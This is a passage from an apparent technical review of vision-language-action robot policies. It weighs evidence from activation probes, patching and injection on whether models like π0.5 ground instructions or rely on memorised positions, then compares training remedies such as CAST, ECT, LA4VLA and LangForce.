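π0.5 tolerated an offset more than twice as large as the one at which the fixed-position program failed completely, so strict replay is the wrong description of it. The two machines control the arm differently, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of this size.

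Much of the apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues may come from how far the objects were moved. Zhou and colleagues don't define their units, but if they used metres, as the simulator does for positions, 0.2 and 0.4 units are 20 and 40 cm. A policy could then follow a 10 cm shift and still fail completely at those distances. The two groups got similar results when they ran nearly the same test. With exchanged positions on Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials for Zhou and colleagues and 34.2% for Chen and colleagues. They still disagree about small offsets, but Zhou and colleagues don't report trial counts or name the model they tested for that claim.

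The behavior also varies by model. Of the 69 Object rollouts, 30 were plain 10 cm shifts. GR00T-N1.7 followed the change in only 11 of the 69, so it followed at most 11 of the 30 shifts, while π0.5 followed 25. GR00T-N1.7 also scored near zero with exchanged positions. Fixed-position replay may roughly describe GR00T-N1.7 on this suite, and perhaps OpenVLA, even though it does not describe π0.5.

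"Positional bias" fits the evidence better than replay does, if the term refers to how the policy chooses its target. But success rates alone can't establish such a bias, because Fei and colleagues changed the target's orientation as well as its position. A robot might find the right object and then fail to grip it from an unfamiliar angle.

Moving an object during a run can also cause failures in a system that memorizes no positions. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that detects each named object again before acting on it. When the researchers moved objects by 10 cm partway through a run, the planner completed 60% of trials. They also found that MolmoAct2, a VLA with a published score of 97.2% on ordinary LIBERO, averaged 18.6% on six LIBERO-PRO tests, and they suggest that it had memorized positions. But those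 tests include changed tasks as well as changed positions, and the average doesn't separate their effects.

The benchmark itself does little to make policies identify objects by sight. Allada and colleagues measured where the Object targets start in the official test scenes. In six of the ten tasks, the target starts at the same point every time. Across all ten, the targets occupy only two areas of the table, 22.1 cm apart, with five tasks in each. A policy could reach the right place by choosing between these areas and then grasp whatever is there, which is how π0.5 behaved when the researchers exchanged the objects. Allada and colleagues don't show that any trained policy learned this. Both policies that Chen and colleagues labelled had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, and policies trained on targets spread across the whole table might choose differently.

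## Evidence from inside the models

When π0.5 picks up whatever object is in the usual place, a video can't show whether the movement depended on the scene or the instruction. Researchers have therefore recorded the numbers that a policy computes between its inputs and its actions, and changed some of them to see how the robot behaves.

### Probes, patching and injection

A VLA represents each piece of text, image patch and planned action as a list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. The numbers at a given layer are called that layer's activations.

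A linear probe tests what information can be read from a policy's activations. Researchers run the policy many times, save one layer's activations, and label each run with some property, such as the type of instruction. They fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label, then test it on held-out runs. A high score means that the layer contains the information in a simple form, but later layers may not use it.

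Activation patching tests whether a policy uses the information in a layer to choose its actions. Researchers run the policy on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true and an altered instruction, and save the activations from the true run. They then repeat the altered run, replacing one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the action changes, that layer carries information that affects it.

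Activation injection extends this to a whole rollout. At every step, researchers overwrite activations with values recorded during another task and watch where the arm goes.

### Information that a probe can read but the policy may not use

Grant and colleagues used probes to tell ordinary instructions from blank and altered ones. The probe on π0.5 was right 99.3% of the time, and they report accuracy over 99% for the late layers of every language-conditioned model they tested. This includes models that behave almost the same with and without text in some suites, as OpenVLA-OFT does on Object.

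An empty instruction, an instruction containing "don't" and an ordinary command differ in obvious ways, so a probe could tell them apart even if the model encoded nothing about their meaning.

In another experiment, they found that the robot's goal could be read from 20 numbers inside π0.5, but changing those numbers seldom changed what the robot did. A classifier applied to the last layer of π0.5's action expert could tell four Goal tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. The team replaced the 20 of 1,024 numbers that best separated the tasks with another task's values. In three of five pairs of tasks, π0.5 still completed its original task every time, and in a fourth it did so 67% of the time. Replacing all 1,024 numbers reduced success to zero in four of the five pairs.

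Chen and colleagues tested whether π0.5's activations could predict which wrong task it would perform. They took 45 Goal rollouts in which an altered instruction had led the policy to do a different trained task. For each rollout, they kept the camera image fixed and computed the activations that the action expert reads from the vision-language model, once with the altered instruction and once with each of the ten trained instructions. They ranked the trained instructions by how similar their activations were to those from the altered instruction.

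Ranking the tasks by activations put the one the robot had actually performed first in 34 of the 45 cases and in the top three in 43. Ranking them by the words their instructions shared with the new one, with more weight on rarer words, put it first in only 22. The activations therefore predict the robot's mistake better than word overlap does, as one would expect if the policy matches a new instruction to the nearest one it knows. Word overlap is a crude measure of sentence similarity, though, and a better one might close some of the gap.

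The ranking used the final layer, which had little influence on its own. When Chen and colleagues replaced that layer's values with those of the original instruction, the planned movement came closer to the original demonstration in 87% of cases, but only by 0.018 on their distance measure. Replacing the values in all layers brought it closer by 0.55.

### Putting a missing instruction back

The clearest evidence that the policies use this information comes from an experiment that kept the camera images live. Grant and colleagues gave the policies the filler instructions of function words and edited the activations at one layer of the vision-language model, using recorded differences between the activations for the true instruction and those for the filler. The table shows in how many trials the robot completed the intended task. SmolVLA was tested on Object and the other policies on Goal.

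| Edit | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Restore the true instruction's values | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | – | – | – |
| Add the difference found at each word position | – | 26 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Add one averaged difference at every position | 113 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 14 of 90 | 24 of 100 | – |
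| Add a random change of the same size | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Add another task's difference | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

In four of the five policies, the instruction's activations are enough to select one of several known tasks in the same scene. The edit for π0.5 worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at 9 or 13, so the vision-language model seems to pass the instruction on early. The edit had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, although that policy depends on the instruction in these scenes as much as the others do. OpenVLA-OFT processes images, text and actions in a single stack of layers, and the edit may not suit that design.

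The averaged edit adds the same numbers at every word position, so it can't convey word order, yet it restored most of π0.5's successes. π0.5 can apparently choose among ten familiar tasks using only something close to a task label. The other policies did much worse with the averaged edit, so this doesn't hold for VLAs in general.

Each edit came from runs of the same task in the same scene. The experiment therefore shows that the policies can use the text to select a task they were trained on, but it does not show how they respond to requests for new tasks.

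### Injecting another task's activations

In their best-known experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during task A, then ran the policy in the scene of task B with the instruction for B. At every step, they replaced the activations in the action expert's last two layers with those recorded during A. The arm followed A rather than B in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes.

That figure is an override rate, which compares directions of movement. The cosine of two actions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For an action $a$ produced under injection, the comparison is

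$$\Delta=\cos(a,a^{A})-\cos(a,a^{B})$$

where $a^A$ and $a^B$ are the actions from ordinary runs of the two tasks. A positive $\Delta$ means that the arm moved more like task A. The standard override rate leaves out ties, which are cases with $\Delta$ between −0.05 and 0.05, and gives the share of the rest that favour A. Suppose that 60 of 100 comparisons are ties, 39 favour A and one favours B. The override rate is then 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, although fewer than half of the comparisons clearly favoured A.

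Ties hardly matter for π0.5, where they make up 0.3% of the comparisons, but they make up 60% for X-VLA.

| Policy | Completed task B | Override rate, ties left out | Share with $\Delta$ above zero, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

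GR00T's two figures are not comparable because the 6.7% is based on the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded action. SmolVLA has no ties because the team classified its episodes by a different rule.

An arm that favours neither task would score about 50%. When Grant and colleagues injected random numbers of the same overall size into π0.5, it favoured A in 45.5% of 200 episodes. The rates for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 are close to 50%, but both are averages of very different results. SmolVLA scored 78.6% when the injection went into its action expert and 25.6% when it went into its vision-language model, where the injection mostly made the arm stall. GR00T N1.5 scored 85.6% on Goal, 52.2% on Object and 33.3% on Long.

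The fairest comparison with π0.5's 99.6% is therefore SmolVLA's 78.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its two parts alternating layer by layer. But because of SmolVLA's code, they also could overwrite only part of each layer's output, so the injection let through some live information that it blocked in π0.5.

### Why an injected policy behaves like a recording

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move. The injection results are much weaker evidence for this than the 99.6% figure makes them seem.

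The overwritten layers are the last ones before the action output. Once they hold the recording, the current image and instruction can't affect the arm's movement. Grant and colleagues confirmed this by also reusing the random noise from which flow matching starts, which made π0.5 produce exactly the recorded action. In most of the simulated runs they didn't reuse the noise, so the arm received the recorded movement plus an error. Such a test almost guarantees a high override rate, whatever the policy does when it can see.

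The amount of fine-tuning data made no difference. Versions of π0.5 trained on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations all followed the injected task in 54 of 54 episodes.

The override rate also only loosely measures whether the arm follows a path. Replaying the recorded steps in random order still gave a rate of 87.0%, compared with 100% in the original order. Grant and colleagues then compared the shapes of whole paths, allowing for differences in speed. The arm's path was closer to task A's in 90.7% of Goal episodes, 86.4% of Spatial episodes and 11 of 24 Long episodes, though they think the differing lengths of the Long episodes distort that comparison.

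Weaker injections are more informative because some live information remains. With a blend of one quarter recording and three quarters live values, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, and success at task B fell from 34 to 19. With an equal blend, 34 of 35 followed A. However, the team blended at two successive layers, and the live values at the second already contained half of the recording from the first. By a rough estimate, the recording made up three quarters of the final mixture, so the 34 of 35 result is less striking than it would be for a truly equal mixture.

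### The UR10e trials

The difference between an injected run and a normal one is easy to see on a physical arm. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials without injection. They tested injection on two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, and this time they reused the starting noise.

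With the block task injected under the toy instruction, the arm performed the block task in 26 of 26 trials. With the toy task injected under the block instruction, it performed the toy task in 18 of 26. In the other eight, it also reached for the toy first, but failed to grasp it and then did something else. The arm performed the wrong task in none of 49 trials without injection, and in one of 48 with random numbers injected.

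They then moved the object of the injected task by 10 to 15 cm. In 50 of 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded coordinates and closed its gripper on empty air or on whatever was there. When two blocks were swapped, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. A shift of about one centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

Without injection, the same policy went to the object's new position when asked to do that task, though the paper gives no count. This comparison matters more than the 50 out of 50 result because it shows that π0.5 normally uses its cameras to find the object and that the injection stops it from doing so. Grant and colleagues accept that the locking to coordinates is a property of the injected program, so it is hard to see how the injected runs could explain failures in ordinary ones.

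The control also agrees with the labelled rollouts in simulation, where π0.5 usually followed a target that had moved 10 cm. One research team describes the policy as tied to coordinates and the other as tracking what it sees, but their results from running it normally are compatible.

### Replacing what the action module reads

Chen and colleagues intervened one stage earlier. π0.5's action expert reads a cache of values that the vision-language model computes from the images and the instruction. At every step of a rollout, they replaced this cache with one computed from another task's first image and instruction. The rest of the action expert still ran, so the intervention itself fixed less of the result than in Grant and colleagues' test.

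The experiment used all 50 pairs of Object tasks in which the injected task's target was also present in the scene, with four rollouts per pair. The arm ended nearer to the injected task's target than to the original one in 109 of 200 rollouts, and in none of the 200 control rollouts that kept the original cache. Replacing the equivalent features in GR00T-N1.7 had the same effect in 121 of 200 rollouts, and again it occurred in none of the controls.

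None of the injected rollouts completed either the injected task or the original one, which the controls completed every time. The cache came from a single image, so the action expert had no current view of the objects or the gripper's progress. That would be enough to prevent a careful grasp, so the failures don't show whether either policy could complete the task with live images.

The outcome depended mostly on the pair of tasks. For π0.5, all four rollouts ended nearer the injected target in 25 of the 50 pairs, and none did in 21. The injection failed in GR00T-N1.7 for 19 pairs, and in 14 of those it also failed in π0.5, which suggests that something about the scenes determines whether it succeeds. The 200 rollouts are therefore closer to 50 independent cases than to 200.

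This experiment shows that the cached values can direct the arm to a different object, but it can't show that the instruction caused the change, because the cache also contained a picture of another scene.

### Which changes of wording affect the action

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed only the text. They took 10,000 moments from demonstrations of the Long tasks and altered the instruction in five ways: a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), a reversed direction ("left" for "right"), an object absent from every LIBERO scene, and an empty string. They then patched the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, layer by layer. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the error of the policy's prediction against the demonstrated action, the effect of layer $\ell$ is

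$$E_\ell=\mathcal{M}\big(a_\ell\leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{true}}\big)-\mathcal{M}^{\text{altered}}$$

where the arrow means putting the true instruction's activations into the altered run. Because this needs a separate run for every layer, they first estimated the effects from the slope of the error, a shortcut called attribution patching, and then checked some layers exactly.

GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 both responded weakly to rephrased instructions and to instructions that named absent objects, but strongly to empty instructions and most strongly to directional ones. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. The effects were concentrated in the early layers of GR00T N1.7's action module, and in the earliest and some later layers of π0.5's action module.

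The shortcut's estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For directional changes in π0.5, the two methods even gave opposite signs, and the exact method showed large effects at several layers where the shortcut showed almost none. Direction words evidently affect π0.5's actions, but the shortcut's ranking of its layers is unreliable. The paper also explains the signs of the effects in two incompatible ways, so the sizes of the effects are more reliable than their signs.

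A large effect doesn't mean that the policy used the word correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the prediction with the original demonstration, so if "left" became "right" and the policy correctly moved right, that would count as an error. They acknowledge that their results show whether language influences the action, not whether the policy interprets the language properly. The directional test also covers different tasks from the others, because it could only include instructions that contained a direction.

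The weak response to absent objects is probably partly due to the choice of suite, because in Long the image is usually enough to identify the task, especially once a movement has started. In Chen and colleagues' labelled rollouts, π0.5 kept to the source task far more often on Long than on Goal when the object's name changed, which fits this explanation.

### Does vision dominate language?

Grant and colleagues wrote in a shorter, apparently earlier version of their study, which covered three models, that "vision completely dominates language" and that the language pathway is "read but not used". They reported that policies did about as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one. The larger study contradicts this, because π0.5 nearly always fails Goal tasks without text. There, they limit the claim to scenes that identify the goal.

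Some of the evidence for visual dominance remains in the larger version, and it is weaker than it looks. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 without an instruction while injecting activations from its "visual pathway", and success on Goal rose from 6% to 80%. But that pathway is PaliGemma, the vision-language model, which processes text as well as images. The activations came from runs with the correct instruction, so injecting them put the instruction back along with the image. Wulff and Cangelosi cite this result as a sign that VLAs are effectively vision-only and say their own findings confirm it, although both of their models reacted strongly to an empty instruction.

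Swapping the two inputs separately gives a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues did this with recorded images from a UR5e, a smaller robot arm, and three versions of π0.5, one with standard fine-tuning and two with their own training method. Replacing only the instruction's part of the cache redirected the planned movement to the other target in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while replacing only the visual part did so in about one fifth. In all three versions, the text influenced the choice of target more than the picture did, though these were predictions for single moments, with no robot moving.

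Studies still disagree about whether π0.5 uses an object's name to decide where to go. Grant and colleagues changed the name in a fixed scene and found no significant difference in where the arm ended up (p = 0.25 on Object, 0.97 on Goal and 0.07 on Spatial). They infer that the policy needs a name to start the task but doesn't use it to choose a destination. In Chen and colleagues' Goal rollouts, however, a new object name usually led π0.5 to the right object or to another trained task. Grant and colleagues compared the average final position for each name, which could hide switches that depend on both the original task and the new name.

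## Experiments that change the training data

If policies ignore or misread their instructions because nothing in the training data penalises it, adding data that does should reduce these failures. Experiments that add such data therefore test both the explanation and a possible remedy.

The earlier example with a bowl and a plate suggests adding data with several tasks in one scene, to rule out the vision shortcut, and data with one instruction in several scenes, to rule out the lookup model.

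### CAST: new instructions for the same scene

Recording several tasks in every scene by hand is slow. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, instead used a vision-language model to invent other instructions for existing recordings, and a simple policy to supply the movements. For a wheeled robot, the method has four steps:

1. A program cuts each recording wherever the robot turns sharply and labels each segment with one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
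2. A small "atomic policy" learns to carry out these commands. It has little reason to ignore them, because each command nearly determines the movement.
3. At the segment boundaries, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes something else the robot could have done, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with the matching command.
4. The atomic policy generates eight steps of movement for that command, which become an alternative ending to the recording.

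The original recordings had no instructions, so Gemini also described what the robot did. The final dataset has 65,000 of these descriptions and 86,000 invented endings.

To explain why this should help, Glossop and colleagues derive a lower bound on the information that the instruction $\ell$ adds about the action $a$ once the scene $o$ is known. Since the command $c$ can be worked out from the action,

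$$I(a;\ell\mid o)\;\ge\;H(c\mid o)-H(c\mid \ell,o)$$

If a scene has two equally common commands and the instruction always settles which one applies, the instruction adds at least 1 bit of information. This bound would be just as high if Gemini consistently described left turns as right turns, so eleven people checked whether 440 labels were correct. They judged about 70% of the invented instructions and 60% of the descriptions to be correct. Most errors were about how the movement related to the scene.

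The policy trained with the invented endings succeeded about twice as often as an otherwise identical policy trained only on the descriptions, a gain of 27 percentage points on 27 tasks in office hallways, a kitchen and a park. The policy trained only on the descriptions could follow "move between the rows of chairs", where avoiding collisions is enough, but it struggled to drive up to a named object.

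For a robot arm, the team generated 500,000 new instructions and actions from 60,000 recordings. If a recording showed corn going into a pot and a plate was also in view, the new instruction could be to put the corn on the plate. In 60 trials per policy with extra objects on the table, the added data again roughly doubled the success rate. Without the extra objects, the two policies did about equally well. This is good evidence for the theory, because the added data helped only where the scene allowed more than one task. More training examples alone would probably have helped in both cases.

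The invented endings have no camera images of their own, so the policy never learns what the scene looks like after the robot departs from the recording. This may partly explain why success on six hallway tasks fell from 63% to about 40% when a person walked in front of the robot. The robot avoided the person but often didn't return to its task.

### LangGap: demonstrations of the new tasks

Hou and Zhao used the same kind of contrast on a much smaller scale. They wrote programs to demonstrate each of LangGap's 16 training tasks about 150 times, and fine-tuned π0.5 on mixtures of new and original tasks. The table shows success on the new tasks for each mixture.

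| Training tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% shows that π0.5 can learn the movement, but not that it uses the instruction, since a policy trained on one task needs no text. The 28% is also weak evidence that it uses the instruction. It is 14 successes in 50 trials, and a policy that ignored its text could average up to 20% if the five new tasks all start from one scene, as Hou and Zhao seem to describe.

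Adding the other original tasks lowered the 28% to 4%, which Hou and Zhao call dilution. The theory doesn't predict this directly, because the instruction was still just as informative in the new tasks' scenes. But both runs had the same number of training steps, so the policy probably practised the new tasks only about one seventh as often in the larger mixture. Including the contrasts may not be enough if they make up too small a share of training.

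The run with 16 new tasks can't show whether contrasts would have improved the policy's use of language, even though it looks like the strongest evidence against adding them. Success on the tasks the policy was practising fell to 6.2%, which is too low to be explained by ignoring the text. The 16 tasks come from three suites, so they cover at least three scenes. A skilled policy that ignored its text could still do one task per scene, which would give at least 3 successes in 16, or 19%. The policy must often have failed to complete any of its trained tasks, so something else went wrong in training.

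### Equivariant Counterfactual Training: new scenes for the same instruction

In Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), Chen and colleagues change the scene so that the same instruction requires a different action. They take a LIBERO demonstration, mirror or shift the layout in the simulator, and transform the gripper's path in the same way. A controller then replays the new path while the simulator records the movement, and they keep the replay if it completes the task. The replay is necessary because the robot stays where it was, so the arm has to reach a mirrored position differently. In the original Spatial demonstrations, for example, the arm always approaches the bowl from the same side for a given instruction, but after a left-to-right mirror it has to approach from the other side.

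The method also pairs each demonstration with its counterpart in training. If $(s,a)$ is the original scene and action, $(s',a')$ the transformed pair, and $L$ the ordinary imitation loss, the paired loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECT}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(s,\ell,a)+L(s',\ell,a')\big]$$

The pairing makes both halves of a pair contribute to the same network update, without adding a new penalty. In π0.5, the two halves also share the random noise that flow matching starts from. Chen and colleagues don't know why the pairing helps. It also changes the balance between original and transformed examples, which may be part of the reason.

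The first attempt, mirroring the Object scenes from front to back, lowered ordinary success from 94% to 24%. The required movement changed greatly, but the most prominent objects stayed in similar parts of the camera image. The policy therefore had the same instruction and a similar image for two different movements, much like the text-blind policy in the squared-error example. Mirroring from left to right kept success at 93%, and shifting the objects after the front-to-back mirror raised it to 97%. A changed scene therefore has to require a different movement and also look different enough for the policy to tell which movement is required.

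A visible difference alone wasn't enough, though. In these early runs on only the Object suite, the versions that kept a high success rate on ordinary trials completed at most 7.6% of trials with two objects swapped, compared with none before. The gains were much larger when the team trained one policy on all four suites.

### What the ECT results test

For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues kept π0.5's language model fixed, trained the rest of the network with and without ECT, and averaged the results of three training runs for each. They also tested ECT on CALVIN and on a UR5e arm. The tests differ in how much a policy needs to use language to pass them.

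| Test | Standard | ECT | What the policy needs from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, two objects swapped | 36% | 59% | Almost nothing, except on Goal |
| LIBERO, changed task | 21% | 28% | The meaning of a new instruction |
| CALVIN, five commands in a row | 58% | 76% | Which known command to carry out |
| UR5e, unseen positions | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 | Which of four known objects to take |
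| UR5e, two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Which of two known cans to take |

The swap test on LIBERO mainly measures whether a policy can handle objects in new positions. Outside the Goal suite, the objects in view still reveal the task after a swap, so a policy could ignore the text, recognise the usual target by sight and find it in its new place. The gain of 23 points shows that π0.5 became less tied to the usual location. Only the changed-task test uses new instructions, and π0.5 gained 7 points on it.

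Most of the improvement in the swap test came from the added scenes, which raised the average to 56% without the pairing. The changed-task score was slightly higher without the pairing, at 30%.

On CALVIN, the paired loss alone raised the result from 58% with standard training to 76%, with no new demonstrations. The original recordings already include the same commands on three of the benchmark's four tables, which have their fixtures in different places. The way training presents these contrasts therefore seems to matter, as well as whether the data includes them, although each result comes from a single training run.

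The UR5e trials involve language more directly, because all four objects were on the table and the instruction named one of them. The standard policy trained on 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout, while the ECT policies trained on 25 per object in each of four layouts, for a total of 400 each. With unseen positions, varying the layout raised success from 3 to 30 of 40 trials, and pairing raised it to 35. In the original layout, success fell from 40 to 37.

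The test with swapped cans provides the best evidence that ECT improved grounding. The coffee can and the coke can traded places, so a policy that went to the usual place would pick up the wrong one. For this test, Chen and colleagues used separate models that had not trained on the swapped layout, so these models must have learned to find each named can by its appearance. However, the can names and the rest of the instruction were all familiar from training.

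Extra practice without the contrasts made little difference. After the standard π0.5 policy practised the original LIBERO tasks through reinforcement learning, with a reward for success, its score on every swap and changed-task test was within 4 points of its starting score. The practice could produce new movements, but the instructions and scenes were the same as before.

### LA4VLA: learning from language without images

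Another way to stop a policy from choosing its action by the scene is to hide the scene. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) first tested how strongly images could override an instruction. They trained a policy with about a billion parameters on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". They then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed. Each row of the table covers 100 cases, and the last column gives the cosine between the predicted and demonstrated movements.

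| Image given to the policy | Moved in the instructed direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The one recorded with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Another from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| One from the opposite movement | 35% | 0.03 |

When shown an image from the opposite movement, the policy went against its instruction more often than it followed it. If the team had tested only with matching images, the policy would have seemed to follow language almost perfectly. The result without an image is harder to interpret because a missing image may disrupt the movement itself.

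To give the instruction more influence, Lin and colleagues used a vision-language model to cut 9,560 recordings into short movements and describe each one. After people checked the results, 33,116 movements remained. Their descriptions left out what the objects looked like. The policy first learned to predict these movements from the description and the robot's state, without images, and then trained normally on the target tasks.

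On Meta-World, average success was 83.0% after pretraining without images, 79.8% after pretraining on the same movements with images, and 69.7% with no pretraining. The useful comparison is between the first two, since they differ only in the images. On LIBERO, the corresponding scores were 95.3%, 94.4% and 92.9%, which are too close together to reveal much about language.

The trials on a physical arm are more informative. The robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three shelf positions, or place a drink in one of nine cells. Only the instruction identified the target. Each policy had 20 trials per task.

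| Pretraining | Button | Book | Drink | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 15% | 40% | 38.3% |
| With images | 50% | 40% | 55% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 85% | 65% | 95% | 81.7% |
| Both kinds mixed | 75% | 85% | 90% | 83.3% |

A policy that ignored its instruction could place the drink correctly only about one time in nine, so the policies that scored 95% with pretraining and 40% without it must both have been using the instruction. Lin and colleagues report success rates but don't count wrong targets, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right target and how much from moving more reliably.

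They also repeated the direction test after pretraining without images. The policy moved in the instructed direction in 99% of cases, and in 95% when its robot state came from an opposite movement. The images were hidden in both tests, so neither shows whether the policy would still follow a conflicting image instead of the instruction, which was the original problem. Finding out would require repeating the test after the policy had trained with images.

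### Do the gains reach distinctions that were not in the added data?

ECT adds no new instructions to LIBERO, so any improvement on changed tasks has to come from using the existing instructions better. The improvement varied a great deal between suites:

| Suite | Original data | Added scenes | Added scenes with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 22.3% | 18.5% | 22.1% |
| Object | 23.0% | 37.3% | 31.3% |
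| Goal | 20.6% | 40.7% | 35.7% |
| Long | 19.5% | 22.3% | 22.5% |

Goal had the largest gain, as the theory suggests. Mirroring its shared scene pairs each of several layouts with several instructions, which rules out both shortcuts. But this pattern didn't hold for GR00T-N1.7, whose Goal score on changed tasks rose only from 10.0% to 10.6% with added scenes. That comparison is less well controlled, because the team compared a model trained on all four suites with the official model for Goal alone.

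On the altered Spatial instructions, π0.5 with ECT got better at following a new destination but not a new object. When the instruction gave a new destination, the official policy still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 rollouts, and the ECT policy did so in only 3. When the instruction named a new object, both policies still picked up the bowl. This difference reflects the training data. Chen and colleagues point out that the Goal scenes in the combined data put the same destination words in different places, whereas every Spatial instruction names the same bowl.

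Some rollouts with a new destination reached it. The annotators' totals imply that, among the 60 Spatial rollouts with a new object or destination, the number that fully or approximately followed the instruction rose from 4 to at least 17. Part of this change may come from the different training recipe, since the official policy's training also fine-tuned its language model.

The ECT policy improved less on verbs. When a Goal instruction had a new verb, it still completed the original task in 67% of rollouts, compared with 85% for the official policy. Mirroring a scene does not train a policy to distinguish "push" from "put", because the verb stays the same in both halves of every pair.

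LangGap's results are similar. π0.5's success rate over all 59 new tasks, including those with demonstrations, was 21.4% at first, 22.8% after training on 45 tasks, and 20.4% after training on 56. Success with a new destination rose from zero to only 5 or 6%. Success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% in the 45-task run and to 85.5% in the 56-task run.

CAST's gains are broader, but it also uses broader training data, including hundreds of thousands of invented instructions. Its tests didn't withhold particular words or relations from training, so they don't show whether the policy can handle a distinction missing from its training data. The UR5e trials could test this by adding to every layout a fifth object that no training instruction names. The policy could then pick up that object on request only by using what its vision-language model had already learned about the object's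 name.

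## Experiments that change the objective, the architecture or the action computed at run time

New demonstrations are expensive to collect, so several groups have kept the existing ones and tried to give the instruction more influence over the robot's behavior. They change the training loss, the way the network combines text and images, or the action computed at run time.

### LangForce: rewarding actions that explain the instruction

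Lian and colleagues changed the loss. Their method, LangForce, adds 64 learned tokens called latent action queries to the vision-language model's input, and the action head receives only the information these queries collect. Each token in the model can draw only on the tokens before it, so the position of the queries determines what they can contain. Training runs the network in two orders:

- **Vision-only branch:** image, queries, instruction. The queries can't draw on the instruction, so the action head learns the scene's usual action.
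- **Language branch:** image, instruction, queries. The queries can draw on both, and the action head learns the demonstrated action from them. The robot uses only this branch at run time.

The vision-only action loss updates the action head but not the vision-language model, so that it can't teach the larger model to rely on the scene. A further term should then push the two branches apart. It comes from a log-likelihood ratio:

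$$\log\frac{\pi(A\mid S,L)}{p(A\mid S)}=\log p(L\mid A,S)-\log p(L\mid S)$$

The ratio is positive when the instruction is easier to guess from the scene and action together than from the scene alone. Its average is the conditional mutual information from the theory, so no loss can raise that average where the data have only one task and one wording per scene.

The full training loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vision}}-\beta R$$

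with $\lambda=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, where $R$ is the version of the ratio that the network actually computes. To get $R$, Lian and colleagues replace the action in $p(L\mid A,S)$ with the queries from the vision-only branch. Those queries depend only on the image, so they can't add any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The $\log p(L\mid S)$ part of $R$ sends no corrections to the network either. In effect, then, $R$ trains the model to predict the instruction from the image by way of the queries, which is not what the derivation set out to reward.

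The method still raised scores. On the four WidowX tasks in SimplerEnv, each addition helped:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% |
| With queries | 57.5% |
| With queries and both branches | 61.3% |
| With the ratio term as well (LangForce) | 66.5% |

Tripling the weight of the ratio term brought success back down to 61.6%.

It is less clear that the gains come from better use of language. The largest gain was on putting an eggplant in a basket (54.2% to 79.2%), a scene with one obvious task. Success at stacking the green block on the yellow one rose only from 29.2% to 33.3%, although that is the task where the training data include both orders and the words matter most. On RoboCasa, average success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. One of the largest gains was on putting a bottle in a cabinet, from 46% to 72%, but the policy trained without text had already reached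 70%. In the two tasks where text had seemed to help most, LangForce scored below the ordinary model (54% against 60%, and 44% against 56%). Those two tasks stood out partly because the ordinary model did well on them, so some decline is to be expected, but the results show no sign of improved language use.

LangForce also averaged 98.4% on LIBERO, where ordinary policies leave little room for improvement. Lian and colleagues did not test it with counterfactual instructions in LIBERO scenes, which would be the most direct check. *ProGAL-VLA* (2026), which also uses a loss based on mutual information, instead tests its policy on requests such as "pick up the block" with several blocks in view, and counts acting on them as a failure.

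### BayesVLA: proposing actions, then choosing among them

Xu and colleagues split their policy, BayesVLA, into two models, one for each factor in Bayes' rule. They first train a prior that proposes actions from the image alone, then a likelihood model that weighs those proposals against the instruction.

Before the robot touches anything, the proposals are grasps from AnyGrasp, a model that other researchers trained on a large collection of objects. The likelihood model combines text and image features to give each grasp a probability. After contact, a separate generator trained on robot demonstrations produces the movement.

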